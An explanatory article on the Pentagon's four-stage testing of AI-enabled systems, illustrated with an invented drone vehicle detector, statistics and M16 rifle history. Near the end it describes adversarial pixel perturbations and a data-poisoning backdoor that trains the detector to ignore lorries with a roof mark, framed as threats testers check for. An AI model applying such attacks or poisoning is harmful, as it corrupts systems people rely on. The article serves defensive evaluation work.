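# Four-stage testing of AI systems: from the algorithm to real users in the field

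## What is tested, and what a test result can show

Four-stage testing checks whether a system that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) works well enough to use. Testers measure the algorithm alone, then people working with it, then the algorithm inside its larger system, and finally the whole system in realistic use by its intended users. The US Department of Defense developed the method between 2020 and 2024. Few military test results are public, so much of the relevant data comes from medicine and other civilian fields.

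A test can cover the AI model, the AI-enabled system, or the people who use it. An AI model is the trained algorithm without users, interface or surrounding equipment. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI, defines a model as a component that turns a given set of inputs into outputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques. Strictly, the algorithm is the mathematical procedure and the model is what results when developers run it on data, but "algorithm testing" usually means testing the finished model. An AI-enabled system is the model together with the hardware, software, data links and interface it needs to do a job.

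In an invented example, a drone photographs a stretch of country, and a model searches the pictures for vehicles. Software cuts each picture into small square tiles, and the model raises an alarm on any tile where it detects a vehicle. An analyst checks each alarm. On test pictures in which people have marked every vehicle, the model finds 950 of 1,000 vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of the tiles without vehicles.

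The first figure, 95%, is the detector's recall, the share of real targets that it finds. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, cannot be calculated from the two figures alone, because it also depends on how many of the tiles are empty. Accuracy, the percentage of all outputs that are correct, needs even more careful interpretation, because a detector that never raises an alarm has very high accuracy if nearly every tile is empty.

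Even if the 95% is right, engineers may have to shrink the model to fit the drone's small computer, and the Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to consider the effects of such compression. The radio link may blur the pictures or deliver them late. After a morning of false alarms, the analyst may start to dismiss real ones. The 95% would still be correct for the model on those test pictures, but a commander needs to know how well the model, drone, radio link and analyst together locate vehicles.

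Buyers have begun to ask for more than one of these facts. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence want a system that can test whether new models meet specified criteria, and the department also wants to know that people and AI work well together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, makes similar distinctions in its ARIA evaluation programme. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* lists model testing for whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming for hostile or malicious use, and field testing with human users in realistic scenarios. The ARIA pilot covers large language models, the kind behind chatbots, so the problem is not limited to drones and cameras.

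### Developmental and operational testing

Long before machine learning, military testers divided tests another way, by purpose and conditions. Developmental testing takes place while a system is being designed and built, to find faults and check whether the system meets its technical requirements. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), includes in this category tests of components and subsystems, of integrated hardware and software, and of compliance with the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the complete system in the environment where they will use it.

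Operational testing also has a legal definition in the United States. Section 139 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, defines it as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions," of weapons, equipment or munitions, or of a key component of them. The purpose must be to determine their effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition also includes evaluating the results.

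Running the hypothetical detector over 1,000 marked vehicles on an office computer does not meet this standard, because the test involves no field, combat conditions or user. A demonstration flight with the manufacturer's own engineers at the screen does not meet it either, however realistic, because those engineers are not typical military users. Under the wording about a key component, the detector itself could be the subject of an operational test, but only in the field and under the same conditions.

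The same section creates a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The Director is independent of the officials who run research and buying, and may advise on developmental testing but may not have any other responsibility for it. This keeps the office that judges the finished system out of the work of getting it ready.

Traditionally, developmental testing came before operational testing. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to the designers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee thought this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons over some 70 years but fails for AI. Its main reason was that developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change (testers call the change in performance after release "drift"), so there is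 no single point when the design is finished and operational testing can begin.

Developmental tests can involve people. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes human-machine teaming among the things to test during development, because flaws in how people and machines work together are expensive to fix late. A test with users is operational only if the users are typical and the conditions are realistic.

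### Why a learned model is harder to test

The department's guidebook treats AI with hand-written rules, such as older expert systems, as ordinary software, to which ordinary software tests apply. Machine learning differs because developers supply a large number of examples instead of writing a procedure for, say, recognising a vehicle. They give corrective feedback for wrong outputs, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the task. An engineer can often read a hand-written rule and work out what it will do with an input that nobody has tried, but can seldom do this from a trained model's parameters.

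A model's behavior depends mostly on the examples it is trained on. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, calls for training data that are both sound and complete. Data are sound if each item is a legitimate example of what the model may receive, and complete if the items together cover the whole range of possible inputs. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because data on rare events are difficult to collect and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated. The National Academies committee considered it certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Its example is a model that mislabels an object because its training never included that object. Such a mistake is more serious when the label feeds a decision about what to attack.

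Testers cannot realistically cover all of a system's operating conditions, which are the full range of places, users, tasks, inputs and opponents that it may meet. Ten factors such as light, season, terrain and camera angle, with only five settings each, give 5 to the power of 10 combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. Deliberate concealment, such as hiding vehicles under nets, would add more.

Testing can work even when there are too many combinations to try them all. An aircraft can meet a great many combinations of height, speed and weather, so testers fly a selection and interpolate between them. This works because an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly from one point to the next. Engineers can usually predict the exceptions from physics, such as trouble near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where the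 exceptions lie. A very small change of input can produce a sharply different output, and unacceptable performance can occur at scattered points throughout the operating range rather than mainly at its edges. Interpolating between test points then makes the model look more predictable than it is.

For the same reason, tests become difficult to repeat exactly. A second flight over the same field is not quite the same test if it produces slightly different pictures and those differences matter.

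The department recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, possibly by different methods. Conventional designed experiments may be enough to measure the average. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends a search in which testers try to make the model fail and use each result to choose the next attempt. These are general warnings, not measurements of a particular model, so a given detector may turn out to be quite steady, but testers cannot assume that beforehand.

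### Confidence intervals and clean records

Since testers can try only a sample of cases, they need to know how far a result on the sample can stray from the rate they care about. The usual tool is a confidence interval. If a model succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate. A model that is right in 90 of 100 trials gets an interval of about 84% to 96%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the interval is about 88% to 92%. Ten times as many trials make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is proportional to 1/√n. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

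NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary released in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of true rate that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions were selected. NIST notes that two language models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. The formula above is suited to generalized accuracy.

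The interval applies only to pictures similar to those in the test. If every test picture shows dry farmland in summer, the interval does not account for how the system performs on snow, and adding more summer pictures will not change that.

The formula also breaks down when nothing goes wrong. With no failures in n trials, p is 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if a clean record proved perfection. Testers need a different calculation for this case, and it is a simple one. Call the true failure rate π. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − π) multiplied by itself n times. The upper limit for π is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, since with any higher rate a clean record would be even less likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives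 the steps:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for large n the answer is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited this approximation to Hanley and recommended it for n above 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

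So 300 trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. They don't support a stronger claim at that confidence level, because a system that fails once in 200 uses on average would still pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% takes around 3,000 trials with no failures.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions that matter. Three hundred successive frames of one parked lorry are closer to a single trial than to 300. An opponent who looks for inputs that make the detector fail is a worse problem, because those inputs are not a random sample, and a failure rate measured under random sampling may then be a poor guide to what will happen.

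A test result also includes only the failures that someone noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, recommends asking of any report of no harm how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to AI systems. In the vehicle example, the analyst checks alarms, and a missed vehicle raises no alarm, so the analyst's records could show no missed vehicles for months while the detector was missing some every day.

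## How the four-part scheme was put together

Before the four-part scheme, the Pentagon tested a new weapon in three steps: the manufacturer's own tests, then developmental testing, then operational testing. Collins, who ran developmental testing for the Department of Defense, and Senechal, who directed testing at the Navy's air systems command, criticised this sequence in *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023). In their account, nobody examined whether a product helped to accomplish a mission until the third step, generally late in development. Programmes seldom set aside time or money to fix serious faults that appear just before fielding, so they often cut functions or accepted weaker performance to deliver on schedule.

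The old sequence did at least end with realistic use. The history of an American rifle shows why that step matters.

### The M16 rifle

The Army first bought the AR15 rifle, which it called the XM16E1 and later the M16A1, in limited numbers for special purposes. According to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), the Army did little formal testing of the rifle in 1963 and 1964. By 1965 troops in Vietnam wanted more firepower, and the rifle became their basic infantry weapon before the Army had time to evaluate it thoroughly. The rifle eventually went through about 250 tests, but only two took place in a tropical environment, the only kind in which soldiers had used it in combat.

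The ammunition also changed. The cartridges in the early demonstrations and tests contained the propellant IMR 4475, which the original specification required. The manufacturer, DuPont, then said that it could not meet the specification's limits on pressure and velocity, when the Army needed 150 million rounds. Army testers approved substitutes, including WC 846, a "ball" powder from the Olin company, without considering how fast the rifle would fire with it. Time's *Defense Powder Pains* reported that the new powder raised the rate of automatic fire from about 850 shots a minute to 1,000 and left a residue that clogged the faster-moving parts. The Army then began fitting a new buffer to slow the mechanism back down.

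Bruno, Krause and colleagues (1968), in *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation*, found that rifles with the new buffer were more reliable with the new ball powder than with IMR powder. Reliability depended on the combination of rifle, buffer and powder, but the Army had no provision for regularly testing rifles and ammunition together.

Results also varied greatly with the test conditions. Bruno and colleagues estimated that the rifle fired an average of 1,922 rounds per malfunction in acceptance tests, 3,040 in endurance tests and 2,293 in troop training, but only 296 in a field test in Panama. They called these gross estimates, but the more than sixfold difference between the acceptance tests and the Panama test is hard to dismiss.

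The best figure, 12,400 rounds per malfunction, came from Southeast Asia. Bruno and colleagues doubted it because it rested on the assumption that troops there had reported every malfunction. Malfunctions also depended on users' habits. During training at Fort Polk, inadequate cleaning accounted for about 78% of reported malfunctions. A manufacturer's engineer who cleaned the rifle carefully before each trial would have seen few of these.

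### Why the old sequence broke down

The three-step sequence suits equipment that changes slowly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), described the problem with applying it to AI in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Some Air Force software used to receive upgrades in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and gradual fielding. Shanahan expected AI updates to arrive within hours or days, especially during a conflict. Without them, he said, a model would become outdated or an adversary would corrupt it.

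Suppose the invented vehicle detector gets a new version every week and a full round of operational tests takes six months. By the time the testers report their results, the model they tested is about 26 versions out of date.

Shanahan wondered whether combat units could test updates themselves, perhaps with a specially qualified person in each unit. The National Academies committee on Air Force testing saw a similar need, because forward bases may lack the data links to send all their data home. According to its report, each update requires aircraft to record what their sensors received and how the model behaved, developers to retrain the model on those records, and testers to check the new version under both the old conditions and the new ones. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this. The few examples the committee knew of, such as the AI programme Project Maven,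 were additions to systems already in service, outside the usual purchasing process.

Ordinary project planning makes the mismatch worse because it assumes that planners know all the tasks in advance and that teams perform each one once. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing notes that machine-learning teams usually train several models before one is good enough, and may change the data or the software along the way. It recommends marking each test in the plan as a single event, a repeated event or a nearly continuous assessment.

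### Testing as a continuum

Collins and Senechal proposed replacing the sequence with what they called a continuum. Before a programme formally begins, testers would write one evaluation framework that sets out what decision-makers will need to know and how to find it out. Contractor, developmental and operational tests would all add to the same body of evidence. Early tests would use mission tasks and conditions taken from later ones, so a contractor might try the vehicle detector on blurred, delayed pictures long before any soldier saw it.

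They suggested Bayesian statistics, a method for updating an estimate as evidence arrives, as one way to combine the results. Suppose that the invented detector finds 95 of 100 vehicles in a laboratory test and 30 of 40 in a flight test. A simple Bayesian estimate that starts with no preference for any rate is

(hits + 1) / (trials + 2)

The flight test alone gives an estimate of 31/42, or about 74%. Adding the laboratory test at full weight raises it to 126/142, or about 89%. If each laboratory trial counts for a fifth of a flight trial, the estimate is 50/62, or about 81%. Someone has to decide how well laboratory results predict performance in flight, and giving them too much weight can hide a poor flight test.

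Using operational conditions early also creates a risk for learned models. If developers train on the pictures that evaluators plan to use in the final test, the test partly measures what the model has memorized. Evaluators can share the kinds of conditions they will test but withhold the test pictures.

Collins and Senechal wanted more simulation because some live trials are impractical or would reveal secret capabilities. They still considered live tests necessary, partly to check the simulations.

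The Pentagon's testing offices had already begun to move this way. The Department of Defense's *About the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments*, which sets out priorities for fiscal year 2022, describes a shift away from the sequence of contractor, developmental and operational testing. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the department, later recommended continuous testing that leads directly into training and operations.

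### From three tests to four

The four-part scheme developed alongside this change, mostly within JAIC and its successor. In a May 2020 article about its test team, JAIC described "algorithm, system, and operational testing on every AI product" but did not list tests of people working with the system as a separate kind. The team had recently bought a test harness, software that runs models on test data and measures properties such as accuracy. It used the harness to compare suppliers' models for a logistics project and planned to make it available across the Department of Defense.

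By October 2021, human-machine testing had its own framework. Jane Pinelis, JAIC's head of testing, presented separate frameworks for human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021). According to her slides, JAIC developed the last two alone and the first with Carnegie Mellon University and two national laboratories, Sandia and Pacific Northwest. JAIC wanted the frameworks to help people who were not AI specialists draft a reasonable first test plan.

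Pinelis described the process as "tailorable", with each step scaled to the mission's needs. A separate list of services the department could buy included algorithm, system, operational and human-factors testing. All four kinds of test therefore existed by 2021, though the list mixed them with other services such as simulation and project management.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), JAIC's successor, announced four testing frameworks on 20 May 2024, covering the model, human-systems integration, systems integration and operations (CDAO 2024). Of the documents from 2020, 2021 and 2024, this announcement is the first to list all four in that order. An earlier text may exist, since JAIC had most of the parts in 2021.

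The content of the 2024 frameworks also suggests that CDAO was completing JAIC's work rather than inventing a new scheme. In 2021 Pinelis divided integration testing into functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security, and CDAO kept all five in 2024. She organized human-machine testing around how a person observes a situation, decides and acts. CDAO used the same cycle, which the military calls the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

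In February 2025 the Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing summarised the four frameworks and placed them within its own version of the continuum. That brought the scheme to government test teams outside CDAO, although the guidebook presents it as one of several approaches and refers to work by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The guidebook calls doing some tests earlier in development "shifting left" and continuing others after fielding "shifting right".

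In the guidebook, CDAO also uses "operational testing" more broadly than US law does. It applies the term to any test under realistic mission conditions, at any point in a system's development. A realistic demonstration flight with the manufacturer's engineers at the screen could count as operational testing for CDAO, even though it falls short of the legal standard. To avoid confusion, the guidebook calls the broader activity "mission-informed" testing.

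### The order of the tests

The official documents do not present the four stages as a strict sequence, although the name "four-stage testing" suggests one. The guidebook says that the four areas overlap and pictures them as pieces of a puzzle. The order also varies between documents. CDAO's resource page, as archived in July 2026, still offered all four frameworks, but in a different order from its 2024 announcement.

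| Date | Document | Order of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | JAIC article | Algorithm, system, operational |
| October 2021 | Pinelis, list of frameworks | Systems integration, human, operational |
| October 2021 | Pinelis, list of services | Algorithm, system, operational, human |
| May 2024 | CDAO announcement | Model, human, systems integration, operational |
| July 2026 | CDAO resource page | Systems integration, human, model, operational |

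These lists name subjects, which need not be taken in order. The guidebook does give one clear rule about order, which is that engineers should join a model to a larger system only after the model has completed its own tests on realistic data and the system is stable. If the combination then has problems, engineers who know how the model performs alone can make informed adjustments. They should also add components gradually and test after each addition. If the results show that the model needs retraining, it goes through algorithm testing again.

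Human-machine testing belongs at more than one point in the sequence. CDAO wants intended users to see a system early and often, beginning with mock-ups of the screen. An experiment by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, shows why. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, described it to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DARPA's air combat program easily beat a human pilot in simulation, so the agency put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Many of the unusual manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation led the test pilots to switch it off, which ended the tests at the start. Wallin concluded that developers cannot wait until operational testing to talk to operators.

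The example also shows the limits of an early human test. A pilot watching the simulation could have warned the developers that a manoeuvre looked dangerous, but only a flight could show how a pilot would react inside the aircraft, with a real risk of a crash.

A sensible plan for the invented vehicle detector would involve analysts at two points. The first could come before the model is finished, while the screen is still easy to change. Testers would show analysts recorded pictures with alarms added by hand, including some false ones, and check whether the analysts understand what an alarm means and have the information to judge it. The developers can test the model alone during the same weeks.

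The second test with analysts should wait until the drone, radio link and display work together. If pictures arrive 20 seconds late, an analyst may have three alarms to check at once. A compressed model may also make different mistakes from the version on the office computer, so an analyst who learned when to trust the earlier version could trust the new one at the wrong moments. Tests of workload, reaction time and reliance on the machine need the combined system or a close imitation of it. The final operational test must come later still because it needs the complete system, but smaller trials in realistic conditions can begin much sooner.

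There is still a good case for running some tests in order. Algorithm tests are cheaper than flights, and a detector that misses half the vehicles on clear pictures is not worth testing for a week in an aircraft. But managers might treat the four parts as gates and keep people from the field away from the system until the last one. Faults would then be discovered late again, which Collins and Senechal blamed on the old sequence.

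Requiring all four stages could also burden systems that do not need them. Wallin worried that the department would get "bogged down in process" if it treated all AI alike, and he argued that software for personnel administration needs different tests from a weapon. Pinelis's rule of scaling each step to the mission partly addresses this worry. But it also lets a hurried programme cut a step to almost nothing, so the rule's value depends on who decides how much testing is enough and what evidence they must give.

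### Comparison with ARIA

The three levels of NIST's ARIA programme (model testing, red-teaming and field testing) only partly match the Pentagon's four kinds of test. Model testing corresponds closely to the Pentagon's algorithm testing. Field testing combines people and realistic use in one level, whereas the Pentagon has a separate framework for human-machine testing, which can begin with a mock-up.

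Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, has its own level in ARIA. The Pentagon guidebook spreads this work across the other tests, with hostile inputs covered under model testing, weak links between components under systems integration, and new enemy threats under operational testing. A separate level makes it harder to forget about attackers, while spreading the work out makes it easier to find attacks that depend on the surrounding equipment, such as false pictures sent through the drone's radio link.

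ARIA has no separate level for systems integration. This matters less for a chatbot used through a web page than for a model that must run on an aircraft's computer, but a chatbot connected to a company's files and payment system raises many of the same problems as the aircraft model. An evaluator using ARIA's three levels for such a chatbot would have to add tests of those connections or rely on the field test to find faults in them.

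## Testing the algorithm alone

In algorithm testing, testers give the model inputs for which they already know the right answers and count how often it is right. In its 2024 framework for this stage, summarised in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, the Pentagon asks testers to evaluate and document both the data and the model. The mission and the rest of the system determine which properties they measure.

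### The task and the operating conditions

Testers first need a written statement of what the model must do and where. "Find vehicles" is too vague to test, because someone still has to decide whether to count a burnt-out lorry, a car half behind a barn, or one that straddles two tiles. A usable statement for the invented detector might require it to raise an alarm on every tile that shows at least a quarter of a car, lorry or armoured vehicle, in daylight pictures taken from 500 to 2,000 metres above snow-free farmland or forest. This statement doesn't cover night, snow or cities, and testers should note that in their report.

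Testers also need to know what the developers trained the model to do well. Training improves a single numerical score, called the objective function. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, this score is the learning procedure's only guidance on what counts as a good output. If the score penalises a missed vehicle and a false alarm equally, training will treat the two errors as equally bad, even though no commander chose that trade-off. The guidebook recommends that testers compare the objective function with the trade-offs in the mission, which generally means talking to the people who will use the system.

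### Data kept apart from training

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some labelled data back for testing. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, they typically set aside 10 to 30%, which they do not use for training or for adjusting the model's settings. They may divide this data into a test set for themselves and one or more sets for outside testers.

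Developers use the rest for training and for validation, which means checking the model during development to help choose its settings. A common method is k-fold cross-validation. Developers split this data into k parts, train on all but one, check the model on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. With 10,000 pictures and k = 5, they train on 8,000 pictures and check on 2,000 in each round.

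The way developers divide data between the training and test sets can ruin the test. A drone that circles a field takes dozens of nearly identical pictures of the same parked lorry. If developers assign these pictures at random, the test set will contain near-copies of the training pictures and the score will be too high. Assigning whole flights or whole districts to one set or the other avoids this. Drawing on its own programmes, CDAO warns that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" and advises testers to save some data for future use.

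Even a properly separated test set becomes less reliable when developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 vehicles, and every version has a true recall of 90%. The standard error of each measured recall is about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score nearly 92% on average by luck alone, so reporting its score would tend to overstate its recall. Testing the chosen version on a fresh test set that only outside testers hold removes this bias.

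The labels need checking as well. When labellers overlook a lorry in a picture and the detector finds it, the test counts the detection as a false alarm. One of the Pentagon's shared tools, RealLabel, uses a model's outputs to pick out labels that may be wrong. This saves time, but if testers correct only the labels that disagree with the model, the model's score can rise while the mistakes it shares with the labellers stay in the data.

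Preparation can also make the test data easier than the data the system will meet in the field. Developers usually clean the data, which may include deleting outliers. For a drone, those could be the strange pictures that matter. Developers may also add synthetic data, such as simulated pictures of a rare vehicle. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests comparing real and synthetic data with principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. If the two sets vary in very different ways, the simulation probably has a flaw. But similar results don't prove that the synthetic data is sound, because usually nobody knows in advance which relationships in the data the model will rely on.

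The mix of examples in the training data matters too. The guidebook uses the word "giraffing" for when a model reports giraffes in pictures that have none, because it was trained on too many pictures with giraffes and too few without. A vehicle detector trained mostly on pictures of convoys could likewise report vehicles in empty fields.

### Recall, precision and base rates

For each tile, there are four possible results. A true positive (TP) is an alarm on a tile with a vehicle, and a false positive (FP) is an alarm on an empty tile. A false negative (FN) is a missed vehicle, and a true negative (TN) is an empty tile without an alarm. The main measures are:

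- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

The invented detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose that 1 tile in 1,000 holds a vehicle. Among 100,000 tiles, 100 then hold vehicles and 99,900 are empty. The detector finds 95 of the vehicles and raises 999 false alarms on the empty tiles. Its precision is therefore

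95 / (95 + 999) = 95 / 1,094, or about 8.7%

The detector is wrong on only 1% of empty tiles, but there are so many of them that more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Testers call the share of tiles that hold vehicles the base rate. On a test set in which half the tiles held vehicles, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. That figure would be accurate for the test set, but a supplier who reported it would badly mislead anyone planning to search open country.

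Accuracy is even less help, since the detector scores about 99.0% and one that never raises an alarm scores 99.9%.

Developers can trade recall for precision by changing the threshold, the confidence level at which the model raises an alarm. If a stricter threshold lowers recall to 85% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the detector raises about 185 alarms per 100,000 tiles instead of 1,094. About 46% of those alarms are real, but the detector misses 15 vehicles instead of 5. The better setting depends on how serious a missed vehicle is and how many alarms an analyst can check.

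No formula settles that choice. The F1 score, for example, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and is about 0.16 for the first setting and about 0.60 for the second. The Department of Defense guidebook objects that F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, when they seldom are in a real mission. If any missed vehicle could be a missile launcher, a commander might well prefer the setting with the lower F1.

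Many models also attach a confidence to each output, and testers should check its calibration. A detector is calibrated if, for every confidence level q,

P(vehicle | confidence = q) = q

so that about 80% of the tiles with a confidence of 80% really hold vehicles. To measure the error, testers sort outputs into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of tiles that really hold vehicles, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. Suppose that 100 alarms have a confidence of 90% and 60 are real, while another 100 have a confidence of 60% and 55 are real. The gaps are 30 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 17.5 points.

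A change in the base rate can also make a detector's calibration wrong. If developers calibrate the detector on a set of tiles where half hold vehicles, a confidence of 90% means the odds that a tile holds a vehicle are 9 to 1. If only 1 tile in 1,000 holds a vehicle, the same confidence means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. This assumes that only the proportion of tiles with vehicles has changed.

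Testers need different measures for other kinds of output. Suppose the detector also estimates each vehicle's position. One version is wrong by 4 metres every time, and another is wrong by 1 metre four times and by 16 metres the fifth. The average error is 4 metres for both. If testers square the errors before averaging, the first version scores 16 and the second 52. The guidebook warns that extreme errors are not unusual in machine learning, so testers who report only the average error could miss the reason to reject the second version.

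### Subgroups and combinations of conditions

The detector's 95% recall is an average. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test vehicles stood in the open and 100 stood under trees, and the detector found 882 of the first group and 68 of the second. That makes 950 in all, or 95%, but recall is 98% in the open and 68% under trees. If the unit moves to a region where 80% of vehicles stand under trees, overall recall should drop to about 74%, with no change in the model.

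Testers can make a weak group more visible by giving each group equal weight. The Department of Defense guidebook describes two averages for models with several classes of output. A micro-average pools all the cases before calculating, so large classes dominate it, while a macro-average is the mean of the separate class results. The same calculation works for conditions such as open ground and trees, where the pooled recall is 95% and the macro-average is 83%. Testers still need the separate figures to see which group is weak.

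Each group also needs enough cases. If the algorithm finds 68 of 100 vehicles in a group, the approximate 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 59% to 77%, which is too wide for many decisions. If testers examine 20 groups that do not differ, they should expect about one to look unusual at the 95% level by chance, so they should retest any group with a surprising result on new pictures of that group.

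Weakness may appear only when conditions combine. Trying every combination is hopeless with ten factors, but testers can choose a small set in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. With three factors of two settings each, four of the eight combinations are enough:

| Season | Light | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Midday | Open |
| Summer | Dusk | Trees |
| Winter | Midday | Trees |
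| Winter | Dusk | Open |

Every pairing, such as winter with trees or dusk with open ground, occurs in at least one row. For ten factors with five settings each, covering every pair takes at least 25 combinations, and in practice a few dozen, compared with nearly 9.8 million for a full test.

Testing fewer combinations can miss some faults. The table has no row for winter, dusk and trees together, so testers would miss a fault that needs all three. Covering every set of three settings among the ten factors takes at least 125 combinations. Testers can use the smaller plan to find weak regions, then add combinations around any where the results look bad or a failure would be especially dangerous. They also need many pictures for each combination, since a single picture of a lorry at dusk is little evidence of how the algorithm handles such scenes in general.

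DataEval, a set of software tools that CDAO funds, helps with the step before this by measuring how balanced an image dataset is and how well it covers the possible inputs. Such tools work from the images and the information recorded with them, so if nobody recorded the season, they cannot directly report that winter images are missing.

### Damaged and hostile inputs

Real pictures arrive blurred, dark or compressed, so testers damage good pictures in controlled steps and plot how performance falls. For the detector, they might blur the test pictures by one pixel, then two, then four. A gradual decline lets them set a minimum picture quality. A sudden drop between two steps is a reason to examine that range more closely. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, made by the software company Kitware and included in the Pentagon's collection, simulates such damage using models of how sensors work.

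Random damage tests how the detector handles accidental changes to an image, but an opponent can choose changes that have a much larger effect. Suppose, as a simplified model, that a detector's vehicle score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Together, the changes lower the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. The deliberate change has 100 times the effect, though a person could not easily tell the two altered pictures apart.

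Attack software applies the same idea to real detectors, which are more complicated than a weighted sum. It calculates which small changes would move the model's output most, applies them and repeats. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Two Six Technologies' Armory automate such attacks so that testers can compare models under the same conditions. An enemy on the ground cannot edit pixels and has to use paint, nets or decoys, so testers use the software results partly to choose which physical tests to run. Attacks through the radio link or other equipment belong to tests of the full system.

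An attacker may also tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. The attacker could add pictures of lorries with a certain mark on the roof and label them as empty, which would train the detector to ignore any lorry with that mark. A clean test set contains no such mark, so recall would look normal. If the attacker altered the data before developers split them, the test set would contain the false labels too, and the model's misses would be scored as correct. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore has testers check the data for poisoning before they evaluate the model.

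Explanation tools can help testers decide what to test next. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. If the map for a lorry in a field highlights the tyre tracks behind it, the algorithm may be relying on the tracks. Testers should then try pictures of lorries on paved roads and count the hits and misses.

### Records and shared software

Testers record the results together with the conditions under which they hold. Developers often use a data card to record where the data came from and how it was prepared and split, and a model card for the model's purpose, version, performance and known limits. For the invented detector, the model card should give the threshold and the base rate behind any precision figure. It should also give the 68% recall under trees, because a later team that receives only the 95% figure could use the detector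 in a forest.

Under the Department of Defense guidebook, verification determines whether a dataset is suitable for training a model, validation determines whether it suits the intended use, and accreditation determines which tests and missions it is acceptable for. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the department required all three for data but had issued no official guidance on how to do them. It had also not published procedures for machine-learning models.

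The software for running these tests developed faster than the rules. After JAIC's 2020 test harness, CDAO wanted tools that many programmes could share. In November 2022 it invited companies to build prototypes for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reported that JATIC would include language processing, systems integration and human-machine evaluation. CDAO's later slides describe a narrower programme, limited to model testing, that began with image classification and object detection. CDAO said it focused on models because tools for testing them can serve many missions, while the later stages of testing require more knowledge of the particular field.

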